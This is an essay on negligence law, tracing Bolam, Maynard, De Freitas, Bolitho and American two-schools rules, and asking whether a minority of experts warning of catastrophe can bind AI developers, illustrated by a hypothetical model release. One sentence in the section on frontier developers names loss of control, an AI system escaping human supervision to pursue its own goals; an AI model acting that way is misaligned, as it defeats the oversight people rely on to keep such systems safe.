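# When a Respectable Minority of Experts Should Constrain AI Developers' Risk Decisions

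## Negligence, divided experts and the dispute over AI risk

Negligence is the area of civil law that makes people pay for harm caused by their carelessness. Most negligence cases concern everyday conduct, such as driving, which a judge or jury can assess from common experience. Others concern specialists' decisions, about which competent specialists often disagree. English courts handle that disagreement mainly through a line of medical cases beginning with *Bolam* (1957). American courts have the "respectable minority" and "two schools of thought" rules. All of these approaches developed in cases about individual professionals, mostly doctors, and individual patients.

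The companies that build the most capable AI models face a disagreement with much higher stakes. Some qualified researchers think these companies are running an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, others do not, and the companies keep building the models. No court in England or the United States has decided whether negligence law can require a company to act on experts' warnings that most of their colleagues think are mistaken.

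### The parts of a negligence claim

A plaintiff suing for negligence (a claimant in England) has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of care the defendant had to meet. *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2001) reports that every American state, with perhaps two exceptions, follows this four-part account. English lawyers use nearly the same list. *AI liability*, a guide to the English position by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives duty, breach, causation and sufficiently foreseeable loss. American lawyers usually treat foreseeability as part of causation.

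The person suing must prove all of this. The American standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which the legal scholar Bryan Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) as more than 50% likely to be true. The English "balance of probabilities" is equivalent. American defendants seldom contest duty, because most courts there recognise a general duty not to create unreasonable risks to others. But courts sometimes find no duty. In *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018), the Arizona Supreme Court held that an employer owed the public no duty over asbestos that its workers carried out of the workplace. The court added that a plaintiff must prove a duty in every case and cannot ask the court to presume one.

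In an American negligence trial, the judge decides whether a duty exists and what standard applies, and the jury decides whether the defendant fell short of that standard and whether that caused the harm. (In England a judge almost always decides all of this.) The argument about breach often comes down to one precaution the defendant did not take, which *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a teaching outline of American law from Lewis & Clark Law School, nicknames the "shoulda done". The plaintiff argues that a reasonable person would have taken this precaution, and must then show that it would have prevented the harm. A plaintiff who picks a modest precaution to make breach easier to prove may therefore be unable to prove causation.

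Negligence liability arises only when somebody suffers harm. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not committed the wrong of negligence.

### Why courts depend on experts

Jurors can judge a driver without help, but they need expert witnesses to decide whether a surgeon chose a sensible operation, or whether three more months of tests would have exposed a dangerous ability in an AI model. These witnesses tell the court what people in the field normally do, which risks they knew about at the time, and whether a given precaution would have worked. American courts weigh expert scientific opinion alongside precedent when they apply the negligence standard, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. A&O Shearman likewise expects AI cases in England to involve experts on the standard of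 care, and perhaps on causation. The causation experts might run simulations with different inputs or safeguards to find out what would have happened.

This works tolerably well while the experts agree. When they split, each side can call a witness with excellent credentials, and the court lacks the scientific expertise to choose between them, so it needs a rule for handling the disagreement. Choi argues that the ordinary test of what a reasonable person would have done suits a community with shared norms and works less well where opinion is "deeply fractured and contested". In software development, for example, people have long tried to define reasonable practice, but the field is still sharply divided and has little evidence that any one approach is safer than another.

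### Frontier developers and the feared catastrophes

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. As Ramakrishnan (2026) describes the process in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the company trains a very large mathematical function on much of the text of the internet, improves it with further training, tests it for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards and releases it. The company can watch for misuse and withdraw access if it offers the model through a website or programming interface, but it cannot recall the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) once it publishes them. The catastrophes that worry the critics include an attack with a biological weapon made with a model's help, large cyberattacks on essential infrastructure, and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human supervision and pursues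 goals of its own. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that some of these dangers arise before release, since a thief could steal a model during development and use it to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Catastrophic risk here means a chance of mass death or comparable damage, up to human extinction.

Courts have barely begun to apply negligence to AI developers. Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly covers them in America today. The first major batch of American suits over AI models includes claims that chatbots contributed to suicides, and at least one that a chatbot contributed to a killing. In England the fullest guidance is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement published in July 2026 by a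 government-backed panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the panel's main conclusions. The panel considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes when it acts autonomously, unless such acts were unforeseeable. It considers liability for a bad actor's misuse unlikely, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse but didn't. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the panel also thinks the maker of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty over unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

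Foreseeability therefore matters a great deal in both countries, and expert warnings already have some legal force in establishing it. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that American courts will more readily treat serious misuse of AI as foreseeable because many experts warn of it and many of the companies acknowledge it. The companies' acknowledgements have become more specific since they wrote. Ramakrishnan reports that OpenAI disclosed in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

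Causing a foreseeable harm is not necessarily negligent. The taskforce compares the maker of a general-purpose AI system to a maker of knives, who knows that some customers will commit violent crimes but does nothing wrong by selling to the public. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because the misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage than the misuse of a knife. Both points seem right. If a third of a field predicts a disaster, the company that causes it will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. But the prediction does not settle whether the company was careless to go ahead, which is the question of breach.

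### A minority as shield and as constraint

Suppose a surgeon uses a technique that only a minority of competent surgeons favour, the operation goes badly, and the patient sues. Several distinguished witnesses testify that they would never have used that technique. In England their testimony does not by itself prove negligence, because *Bolam* normally protects a professional who follows a practice that a responsible body of opinion accepts as proper. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) takes *Bolam* to govern clinicians who use AI as well. Choi describes a similar American rule, under which following a minority tradition in medicine or law counts as due care, however strongly practitioners of other traditions object.

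The other surgeon uses the technique that most surgeons favour. A minority has warned for years that it is dangerous, and the patient suffers exactly the injury they described. This patient's lawyer wants to use the minority's opinion as a constraint that binds someone who rejected it. But *Bolam* supports the surgeon, because the majority is a responsible body of opinion.

A rule that lets a professional follow either of two schools does not let either school, large or small, condemn the other's followers. If the law does allow a dissenting minority (here, the qualified experts who think that a developer's decision carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe) to constrain a developer that disagrees with them, it must therefore do so in some other way. A court might find that the majority's reasoning does not stand up. Or it might decide that AI developers do not qualify for the professional's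 rule and owe ordinary reasonable care, under which industry custom is only evidence. Choi, however, suggests that the professional's rule is arguably the better fit for AI, since practices are changing fast and different approaches need room to develop. That rule would protect developers who follow either school, although Choi thinks that even it would treat obviously unacceptable practices as negligent.

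The argument for a shield is that judges are poorly equipped to settle scientific disputes, and that a profession would stop learning if only the majority view were safe from lawsuits. Judicial modesty is also a reason to reject the constraint, because a minority that could bind everyone else would hold a veto, and almost any large project has qualified opponents. The opposing argument is that AI developers' mistakes can harm people who never accepted the risk. A surgeon who follows the wrong school of thought harms patients who at least agreed to an operation, while a developer that does so might kill thousands of strangers who agreed to nothing. That difference is a reason to hesitate before extending the shield from medicine to AI, but it does not show how much weight the dissenters should get.

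### Stopping, taking precautions, or inquiring and disclosing

Much depends on what the minority's warning is supposed to require of the developer. The largest demand is that the developer not train or release the model at all. A more limited one is that it go ahead with further precautions: longer testing, stronger safeguards, or a staged release that gives the operators of critical systems time to fix their weaknesses first. The smallest is that it find out why the dissenters are worried, check whether they are right, and tell the people at risk or the authorities what it found.

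In a lawsuit, each of these would be a different untaken precaution, and the plaintiff would have difficulty with a different element of the claim. If the plaintiff argues that the developer should have stopped, causation is fairly simple, at least if no other company's model would have done the same damage. But the plaintiff must persuade a court that a reasonable company would have given up everything the model offered because a minority of experts warned against it. A plaintiff who argues only that the developer should have looked into the warning can show breach much more easily, since a minority too small or too speculative to justify a halt might still justify an inquiry. That plaintiff must then prove that an inquiry would have found something and that the finding would have changed what the company did.

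Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, because what they learn may be used as evidence against them. A rule that penalised companies only for warnings they had studied would reward those that never investigated. To avoid this, a court would have to treat the failure to investigate as a possible breach in itself.

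### The release example

A hypothetical case shows how these distinctions apply. A frontier developer plans to release a new model. Of the qualified specialists who answered a survey, 70% put the chance that the model causes 10,000 deaths at 0.01%, and 30% put it at 2%. Another 90 days of testing would cost $100 million and reduce the risk by a quarter. Two rival companies would release their own models without such testing.

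All of the figures are invented, and they are tidier than those a court would see, since real surveys of AI researchers are harder to interpret. But the situation is realistic enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that under competitive pressure one company's irresponsible practices can weaken the others' reasons for care, and the two rivals illustrate this difficulty. Companies do sometimes delay, though, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it held back the public release of a model because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

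The majority in the example also sees some risk, but it puts the chance of disaster at one in 10,000, while the 30% minority puts it at one in 50. Stopping would mean cancelling the release, and the obvious further precaution is the 90 days of testing. To inquire and disclose, the developer would have to find out what the minority knows or assumes that the majority does not, and disclose that the experts disagree.

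Suppose the developer skips the testing, releases the model, and 10,000 people die. Nobody would dispute the damage. The bereaved families would probably establish a duty in most American states, but would have a harder time in England because of the taskforce's doubts about general-purpose models. Causation would be seriously disputed, because the testing would have removed only part of the risk. To prove breach, the families would call witnesses from the 30%, while the developer would call witnesses from the 70% and point out that both of its rivals made the same choice. If the court applied the *Bolam* test for doctors, the developer would start with far more expert support than the surgeon with the unpopular technique had. The families would then have to show that the majority's opinion does not deserve the court's respect, or that a rule made for doctors does not protect a company that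 releases AI models.

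## The responsible body of opinion, and how small it may be

The developer in the release example would point to its 70% as a responsible body of opinion. In English law, that phrase comes from a February 1957 trial in which a High Court judge explained negligence to the jury deciding an injured psychiatric patient's claim.

### The *Bolam* case

John Bolam, a car salesman with severe recurrent depression, entered the Friern psychiatric hospital in 1954. He agreed to electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to induce a seizure. The hospital did not usually give patients muscle relaxants or hold them down, but it placed nurses on both sides of the couch in case they fell, according to *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus* (2018), by the medical defence organisation MDDUS. Bolam had no serious complications from the first treatment, but the convulsions during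 the second broke his pelvis on both sides.

*Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)* (Brooke, 2015) is a lecture by a former appeal judge who had defended doctors as a barrister. It lists Bolam's three complaints: nobody had given him a relaxant, restrained him, or warned him of the risk.

Doctors disagreed about all three. The student case note *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* explains that a relaxant carried a very small risk of death, while treatment without one carried a small risk of fractures. A firm body of medical opinion opposed using relaxants in such cases. MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men* reports that Bolam's expert called the lack of restraint "foolhardy", but a number of competent practitioners thought that less restraint meant fewer fractures. The same expert always warned his patients, but the hospital called three doctors who did not. One thought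 the dangers minimal, and said he did not want to give a mentally ill patient the chance to refuse the only treatment that might help. Another feared that the full details would drive patients away.

The judge, Mr Justice McNair, told the jury to measure a doctor against an ordinary competent doctor, who need not be among the best, rather than the ordinary person on the Clapham omnibus, who lacks medical skill. In the sentence that made the case famous, he added that a doctor is not negligent if he has followed a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men" who have the relevant skill. *Doctor Knows Best?* (Keown, 1995), a critical study of the test, also quotes McNair's restatement that a contrary body of opinion does not make such a doctor negligent. By Brooke's account, McNair steered the jury strongly, suggesting that it might well see nothing to criticise in a doctor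 who did not stress dangers he believed to be minimal. The jury found for the hospital.

The jury therefore never had to decide whether relaxants were a good idea. It had to decide whether responsible doctors accepted treatment without them, and the witnesses could tell it that. (English courts now treat the third complaint, about the missing warning, quite differently.)

### When a judge prefers the other side's experts

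*Bolam* was one trial judge's direction, but the House of Lords, then the highest court for English civil cases, gave it a strong reading in *Maynard v West Midlands*, reported in 1984. Doctors thought their patient probably had tuberculosis but might have Hodgkin's disease, which at the time was fatal without prompt treatment. A sputum test would have confirmed tuberculosis, but the result would have taken some weeks. The doctors decided not to wait and performed an exploratory chest procedure with a known risk of damage to a nerve that serves the voice box. They performed it competently, but it damaged the nerve.

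The trial judge heard experts on both sides, found the patient's expert more convincing and held that the doctors should have waited. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and the House of Lords upheld the reversal. *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, an online digest of the case, quotes Lord Scarman as saying that professional problems have "seldom any one answer exclusive of all others". A judge's preference for one body of competent opinion over another does not establish negligence if an equally competent body supports what the doctor did.

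This departs from how trials normally work. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in a Singapore law journal, objects that choosing between competing witnesses is one of a trial judge's main tasks in any other kind of case. After *Maynard*, if five experts condemned a treatment and three defended it, an English judge who thought the five were right would still normally have to find for the doctor.

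### Eleven surgeons in a thousand

Neither case settled how many experts make up a responsible body of opinion. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), a patient developed a different, intractable pain after an operation on her spine. Her surgeon suspected that something was pressing on a nerve root and operated again to find out, although neither her symptoms nor her scans clearly showed it. The patient's experts said that nobody should explore a spine without such signs. The surgeon's experts, who were specialists in spinal surgery, considered the operation necessary to confirm or rule out the compression.

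About eleven of the country's more than a thousand orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons confined themselves to spinal work. The patient argued that so small and unrepresentative a group could not be a responsible body. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument and held, according to the summary in Casemine's *De Freitas v. O'Brien*, that the test is the group's reputation, respectability and expertise, not its size. The trial judge had found that the surgeon falsified his operation notes and lied about them under oath, but the surgeon still won because the court thought the decision to operate was justified regardless of the notes.

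Eleven in a thousand is only about 1%, but the figure depends on whom one counts. Medical Law Reports' *De Freitas v O'Brien and Connolly* (1995) lists among the issues whether spinal surgery had become a sub-speciality with its own standards. If it had, most of the thousand were outside the relevant field, and the eleven were a large part of it. But a handful of enthusiasts for a risky technique can abuse this reasoning by calling themselves a speciality, so that only people who already use the technique count as qualified to judge it. The court's insistence on respectability is meant to prevent that, and how well it does so depends on how closely a judge examines the group's credentials.

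English judges have continued to accept very small groups as responsible bodies of opinion. In *Tracy Holdsworth v Luton Dunstable University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust*, a 2016 case about a knee operation described by the barristers' chambers 12KBW, the hospital's own expert said that only a small minority of orthopaedic surgeons would have operated and that he was not one of them. The judge was impressed by his candour and found that a responsible body would have operated.

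### The American versions

American courts start from a similar idea but disagree about how many practitioners must support a practice. The most generous version is the respectable minority rule. *Standard of Care* (1993), from The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, explains that "respectable" here means both well regarded and reasonably large. In *Leech v. Bralliar* (1967), a federal court in Arizona considered injections intended to strengthen the ligaments of whiplash patients, a treatment the profession in general had not accepted. The court nevertheless said that a method used by a respectable minority of physicians was not malpractice as a matter of law. A Texas appeal court quoted that passage when it adopted the rule in *Hood v. Phillips* (Stephenson, 1976).

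Pennsylvania law requires more. In 1979, the surgeon John Chidester operated on Billy Jones's leg, using a tourniquet that he tightened and released at intervals to keep blood out of the way. Jones suffered nerve damage that left him with drop foot, or difficulty lifting the front of the foot. Experts for each side disagreed about whether the tourniquet was acceptable. The trial judge told the jury that the surgeon was not liable merely for choosing a treatment that a "reputable and respected body" of experts supported, and the jury found for Chidester.

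In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), Pennsylvania's supreme court ordered a new trial. Justice Papadakos explained that because two schools of thought are a complete defence to malpractice, the approval of a "small minority" is not enough. A "considerable number of recognized and respected professionals" in the defendant's area of expertise must advocate the treatment, though they need not be a majority. The court declined to name a figure. It drew on an earlier Pennsylvania case, *Brannan v. Lankenau Hospital* (1980), about doctors who delayed giving antibiotics to a man with a suspected tear in his gullet. An expert in that case had conceded that a "small respected body" of practitioners would have waited, and the court thought this fell far short of what the defence requires.

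The eleven spinal surgeons in *De Freitas* would probably fail that test if a Pennsylvania court compared them with all orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons, but they might pass if it compared them only with other spinal surgeons. A court that requires a considerable number must therefore still decide whom to count, as an English court must.

In *Hood v. Phillips*, Justice Johnson (1977), writing for the Texas Supreme Court, rejected both the respectable minority rule and the considerable number test, because a jury might think that "a poll of the medical profession" sets the standard. The court asked instead whether a reasonable and prudent doctor would have undertaken the treatment in the same circumstances, including the patient's health and the state of medical knowledge. The case concerned Dr John Phillips, who treated emphysema by removing a carotid body, a small sensor in the neck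 that helps to regulate breathing. He said that he had performed the operation between 1,200 and 1,500 times by 1966 and that it had helped 85% of his patients, but he admitted that it was highly controversial. Three physicians testified against it, and one said that doctors around the world had tried it, found it useless and abandoned it. The court sent the case back for a new trial.

In *Panacea or Pandora's Box*, a student note on the Pennsylvania decision, Brown (1993) prefers the Texas test. Brown thinks counting supporters biases juries against experimental treatments, which have few supporters at the start, and predicts that Pennsylvania's lawyers will argue about what number is "considerable". Both criticisms are fair, but the Texas test gives a defendant less certainty. A doctor whose treatment has a large and respectable following has a complete defence in Pennsylvania, whereas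 a Texas jury can hear about the same following and still decide that no prudent doctor would have used it.

The difference affects whether a minority can act as a constraint. The 1993 *Standard of Care* page states that jurors may adopt the minority's standard and find a doctor negligent for following the majority. AI's critics would want that power. But the page cites no case for the statement, and Pennsylvania law contradicts it. As early as 1922, in *Remley v. Plummer*, a case about a steelworker who died during surgery on his finger, a Pennsylvania court held that doctors were not negligent when they had adopted the view of most of the physicians who testified. The statement is more consistent with the Texas test, which gives neither school automatic protection.

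### Proving that a school exists

In England the claimant must prove breach, and so must persuade the judge that no responsible body would have supported the defendant. In practice the defendant calls experts who say that one would. Texas also puts the burden on the patient. In Pennsylvania the defendant must prove that there are two schools, but *Jones* says that this "should not prove burdensome". If an expert gives factual reasons for thinking that a considerable number of colleagues agree, the defence goes to the jury, which decides whether to believe it. Justice Zappala objected vehemently, arguing that the judge, not the jury, should decide whether two schools exist.

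The same court later considered, in *Gala v. Hamilton* (1998, FindLaw), whether the expert needs any written support. Two surgeons had removed a benign tumour from a nerve in Hiren Gala's neck under local anaesthetic, so that his responses would help them identify the nerves. They misidentified the crucial nerve and injured it. Gala's expert said that general anaesthetic would have allowed a better view. The surgeons' experts said that many reputable surgeons operated in that part of the neck under local anaesthetic, but no one could find a publication on which anaesthetic to use for this kind of tumour.

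The court held that testimony alone can establish that a school of thought exists. Doctors often share knowledge by word of mouth, at conferences and on ward rounds, and where nothing has been published on a question, no defendant could meet a requirement of publication. The patient's lawyer can still raise the lack of publications in cross-examination.

But experts need some basis for their testimony. The court contrasted *Tesauro v. Perrige* (1994), in which an oral surgeon had injected alcohol near a patient's empty tooth socket. One of his two experts supported the method by citing a 1975 textbook and a manual from a residency that ended in 1961. Neither had used or taught the method, and the defence failed.

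Two dissenting justices in *Gala* wanted to require at least published teaching as proof of a school of thought, which they argued is "more than a spontaneous agreement among an ad hoc group of colleagues". They pointed out that one defence expert claimed worldwide support for local anaesthetic but could name only a missionary surgeon who worked in India, where hospitals were scarce. Their worry seems justified, because if an expert can prove that a school exists just by saying so, courts may in practice find it hard to distinguish a view held by a considerable number of experts from one held by a single confident witness.

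### Why courts defer, and the main objection

Judges have relied on both usual arguments for shielding doctors from liability, that courts lack expertise and that the profession needs to keep learning. Concurring in *Jones*, Justice McDermott listed choices on which doctors differ, such as whether to chill or heat, or to cut or wait, and said that laymen cannot say which is best. In 1895, a Colorado court told doctors that they experimented at their peril. The *Hood* court rejected that rule because doctors need room to experiment for patients to benefit from new treatments.

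A further reason is that some bad outcomes are unavoidable, as *Bolam* and *Maynard* show. A relaxant might have killed Bolam, but he broke his pelvis without one. Maynard's doctors had to risk either damaging her voice or leaving a fatal cancer untreated. Some patients will suffer whichever course a doctor takes, and an injured patient can find sincere experts who would have taken the other. Without some protection, doctors could be found negligent for either choice.

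The main objection is that these rules let a profession set its own standard. Keown finds McNair's direction ambiguous. It might mean that a court decides what care is reasonable in the light of medical practice, or that ordinary practice is reasonable by definition. Lord Scarman came close to the second reading in *Sidaway*, a 1985 House of Lords case, when he said that "the standard of care is a matter of medical judgment". Brooke points out that judges did not defer to solicitors in the same way, because they thought they knew good legal practice when they saw it. When Brooke began at the bar in 1963, doctors felt that it "wasn't really cricket" to testify against one another, so a defendant could find supporting experts much more easily than a patient could find critical ones.

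Defenders can reply that *Bolam* only ever protected practices accepted by a responsible body of doctors, and that a court decides whether a body is responsible. Since *Bolitho* (1997), English courts have also had an express power to reject a body's opinion if it does not withstand logical analysis, as Quarterly Medical Law Review's *Three lessons from ex-footballer’s successful clinical negligence claim* (2026) notes. This reply is reasonable for technical disputes, since a judge who overrules eight neurosurgeons about nerve roots is probably making a mistake. It is weaker for questions that medical training does not answer. Keown also draws this distinction, and thinks the courts went most wrong when they let doctors decide matters outside medical competence, such as how much a patient is entitled to know. How much danger a company may impose on strangers looks like such a question, even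 though the size of the danger is a technical matter.

### The release example under these rules

If an English court applied *Bolam* to the developer that released its model without the 90 days of testing, the developer would not need 70% of specialists on its side. (Whether AI developers count as professionals is a separate difficulty.) If the percentages were reversed, and 70% of specialists put the chance of 10,000 deaths at one in 50, the remaining 30% would still be a far larger share of the field than the eleven surgeons in *De Freitas*. Even if nearly all specialists disagreed with the developer, their numbers alone would not show breach.

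The families do have one good argument within the rule. *Bolam* protects a practice that experts accept, not a forecast. The specialists surveyed were asked how likely the disaster was, but not whether releasing the model without more testing was proper. A specialist who puts the risk at one in 10,000 may still think that a company should spend the 90 days.

The rivals' specialists would probably fill that gap for the developer. If they testified that they had considered the same tests and judged them unnecessary for their own models, they would resemble the experts in *Gala*, who defended a practice from experience, rather than those in *Tesauro*, who had only read about it. The families would answer that these witnesses work for companies with a commercial interest in skipping the tests, and that some may have had no say in the decision. Those are good reasons to question whether the group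 is responsible, but a judge who found even a few of the witnesses independent-minded and well qualified would probably have to accept those few as a responsible body under *De Freitas*.

A Pennsylvania court would require the developer to prove that a school of thought supported its practice. The developer could easily do so, because 70% of the field agrees with its estimate of the risk and two rivals follow the same practice. The families would have their best chance in Texas, where the jury would consider what a reasonable and prudent developer would have done. The other 30% of the field could try to persuade the jury that no such developer would have released the model untested.

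Suppose instead that the developer heeds the warning, spends the $100 million and releases the model 90 days late. A hospital that had planned to use the model sues, claiming that patients died because of a needless delay. The hospital may well fail to establish that the developer owed it a duty. If it succeeds, it can call witnesses from the 70% to say that the extra tests were a waste of time, but under *Bolam* their evidence will not be enough, because the 30% who feared a disaster are easily a responsible body. In Pennsylvania 30% would probably also be a considerable number. A developer that acted on the dissenters' warning could therefore rely on it as a defence, but the warning would give the bereaved families very little help in suing a developer that did not act on it.

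## When a court may reject professional opinion

To win against a developer that 70% of specialists support, the bereaved families in the release example would have to show that those specialists' opinion does not deserve the court's respect. The leading English authority for this argument is *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, in which a family made the argument before the House of Lords and lost in November 1997.

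### The *Bolitho* case

In January 1984, two-year-old Patrick Bolitho was admitted to St Bartholomew's Hospital in London with croup, an infection that narrows a child's airway. According to *Bolitho V. City and Hackney Health Authority* (Spencer, 1998), the hospital sent him home on the 15th, then readmitted him a day later and assigned him his own nurse. At about 12.40 pm on the 17th, he turned white and began to make what the ward sister described as "awful" sounds as he breathed. She bypassed the junior doctor and called the senior paediatric registrar, Dr Horn, who promised to come but did not. Patrick was soon pink again and walking about.

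The same thing happened at 2 pm. Dr Horn was in a clinic and had asked the junior doctor to go instead, but the junior doctor's pager had flat batteries. Half an hour later Patrick's breathing and heart stopped. The staff took nine or ten minutes to revive him, and by then he had catastrophic brain damage. He later died, and his mother continued the lawsuit.

The health authority admitted that Dr Horn had breached her duty by neither attending nor sending anyone who did, but denied that this had made any difference. Both sides agreed that only intubation (putting a tube into the windpipe to keep it open) before the third episode would have prevented the cardiac arrest. PolyU's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority 1997 (House of Lords)* quotes the two questions the court therefore had to answer: what Dr Horn would have done if she had come, and, if she would not have intubated, whether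 that would have been negligent. *Bolam* governs only the second, because the first is a question of fact. Without the second question, a doctor could escape liability for staying away by testifying that she would have made another mistake on arrival.

The trial judge, Mr Justice Hutchison, believed Dr Horn when she said she would not have intubated. He then heard eight medical experts on whether she should have. Five said any competent doctor would have intubated, at least after the second episode, because Patrick's breathing was gradually failing. The other three thought that a child in gradual decline would not have recovered so well between episodes, and that a plug of mucus had probably blocked his airway without warning. The judge was most impressed by one of the three, Dr Dinwiddie, a consultant in children's respiratory disease at Great Ormond Street.

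Hutchison admitted that the family's argument appealed to him "as a layman". Two frightening episodes made a third likely, and intubation looked like the safe choice. But he thought accepting the argument would mean replacing the doctors' views with his own, so he dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision by a majority, and the House of Lords did so unanimously.

Intubation was riskier than a layman might think, because a doctor would have had to anaesthetise a small child and put him on a ventilator, which carries some risk of injury and death. Dr Dinwiddie believed the risk of respiratory collapse was small and preferred it to the risks of intubation. The Lords could not call that preference illogical.

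Medical and legal critics have objected to the result. R. D. Jones, an anaesthetist and barrister, argues in *Case analysis* (2002) that the court should have asked whether the hospital had a safe system for a child whose airway might close, rather than whether one doctor would have intubated. Spencer points out that nobody knows what Dr Horn would have found if she had come when called, because of her own breach. He thinks judges should assume that the missing examination would have favoured intubation. A developer that skips a safety test leaves a similar gap in the evidence.

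### What the experts must have done

The Lords did not accept that expert support always decides a case. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, with whom the other four judges agreed, noted that earlier courts had described the body of opinion that protects a defendant as responsible, reasonable or respectable. He took those words to mean that the experts must be able to show a logical basis for their opinion.

A judge applying this logical-basis test first asks whether competent experts genuinely hold the opinion the defendant relies on. If they do, and the practice has dangers as well as advantages, the judge asks whether the experts "directed their minds to the question of comparative risks and benefits" and reached a defensible conclusion. If they failed to do either, they are not a responsible body on that point, and the judge may find negligence even though distinguished witnesses testified that there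 was none.

A conclusion can be defensible without being right, or better than the other side's. Lord Browne-Wilkinson would reject only an opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all", and he expected judges to reject an opinion on this ground very seldom. If leading experts in a field hold an opinion, that alone usually shows it is reasonable. Weighing medical risks also takes clinical judgement, which a judge can rarely exercise without experts. He also worried that claimants would use the test to ask judges to pick the better of two logical views, which *Maynard* had ruled out.

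*The Bolam Test Lives On* treats this caution as a surrender. To find for the patient, a judge must call the defendant's witnesses irresponsible, and few judges will want to say that of an eminent doctor. The comment predicted that patients would almost never succeed. Patients have fared somewhat better than that in later cases, as they did in the two earlier cases that Lord Browne-Wilkinson used to show that courts could reject professional opinion.

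### Dangerous habits in medicine and conveyancing

In *Hucks v Cole* (1968), a doctor treated a maternity ward patient's septic spots with tetracycline, an antibiotic. The spots had not healed when the course ended, and he knew they contained organisms that could cause septicaemia (blood poisoning), but he did not switch to penicillin. She developed severe septicaemia. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would not have given penicillin either. The trial judge still found the doctor negligent, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

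Lord Justice Sachs described the problem as a gap in professional practice through which doctors knowingly ran a risk of grave danger. He said a court must "anxiously examine" such a gap "however small the risk", particularly if doctors could avoid the danger easily and cheaply. If the court finds no proper basis for the gap and concludes that running the risk was definitely unreasonable, it must say so. Sachs gave great weight to the fact that other doctors would have done the same, but he did not treat it as conclusive, because their reasons might be left over from ideas that medicine had abandoned.

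The other case, *Edward Wong Finance Co Ltd v Johnson Stokes and Master*, came from Hong Kong, whose final court of appeal was then the Privy Council in London. In January 1976 a finance company lent $1.355 million towards the purchase of a factory floor in Kowloon. Its solicitors, a firm of the highest repute, sent the money to the seller's solicitor, who practised alone, in return for his promise to deliver the title documents within ten days. He disappeared with the money. Nearly every solicitor in Hong Kong completed sales this way, but the Privy Council held that the lender's solicitors had been negligent.

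The Court of Appeal's *Patel & Anor v Daybells (A Firm)* (2001) gives the reasoning in detail. Lord Brightman asked whether the practice carried a foreseeable risk, whether the solicitors could have avoided it, and whether they were negligent in not doing so. He considered the risk remote but foreseeable, and a committee of Hong Kong's Law Society had warned in 1965 that the practice involved some danger. The solicitors could easily have avoided the risk by making out a separate banker's draft to the seller's mortgage lender. He saw real advantages in the Hong Kong method and did not want to discourage it.

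These two cases are the closest English authorities to what AI's critics want a court to say. In both, a profession had grown used to a grave and avoidable danger, and the court held one of its members liable for doing what the others did. Neither court needed a dissenting school of thought to do so. The committee's warning in Hong Kong mattered as proof that the profession knew of the risk, and the AI minority's warnings could serve the same purpose. The families might not need the minority's figure of one in 50, because the majority's figure of one in 10,000 is also a known risk of grave danger.

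The comparison is weaker on cost. Another antibiotic or a second banker's draft costs very little, whereas the developer would have to spend $100 million and wait 90 days to remove a quarter of the risk. Neither court told the profession to give up the activity, so the cases support a demand for further precautions much better than a demand that a developer not release its model at all. *The Bolam Test Lives On* adds that *Edward Wong* was about lawyers, whose habits judges feel able to criticise. Few judges will feel as confident criticising how AI models are tested.

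*Patel* also shows how a common practice can survive a claim of negligence. The Patels' company was buying a London sports ground, and their solicitor paid for it relying on a promise from the seller's solicitor to clear the seller's mortgage. The bank was owed more than the seller's solicitor had realised and did not release the mortgage for four years. The Patels argued that relying on such promises was negligent however many solicitors did it.

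The Court of Appeal accepted the principle of *Edward Wong* but found the English practice defensible. A buyer could enforce the promise quickly in court, and professional compensation funds backed it. Dealing directly with the seller's bank would have added expense and sometimes delay, and might have weakened the buyer's right to rely on the promise. The judges were sceptical at first but came to accept that solicitors had better reasons than "complacency, conservatism, inertia" for keeping the practice. The defendants did not have to prove that the alternative was unworkable or more dangerous. A court would probably also accept an AI industry's decision to forgo longer tests if the industry could explain its reasons as clearly.

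### How judges test an opinion

Lord Browne-Wilkinson left trial judges to decide what counts as a logical basis. Mr Justice Green set out working principles in *C v North Cumbria University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2014), which the High Court's *Luc Jones v Taunton and Somerset NHS Foundation Trust* (2019) quotes at length. A court should give substantial weight to a competent body of opinion that finds the defendant's conduct reasonable, even if another body condemns it. But the court cannot delegate the decision to the witnesses.

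Green judges an expert witness by good faith, competence and responsibility. He considers an opinion worthless without good faith, though good faith alone is not enough. Competence comes from qualifications and experience. Long service in the NHS counts for a good deal in a case about an NHS hospital, while someone who retired ten years ago and now only writes expert reports may have lost touch with practice. To Green, a responsible witness avoids extreme positions and makes concessions where they are due.

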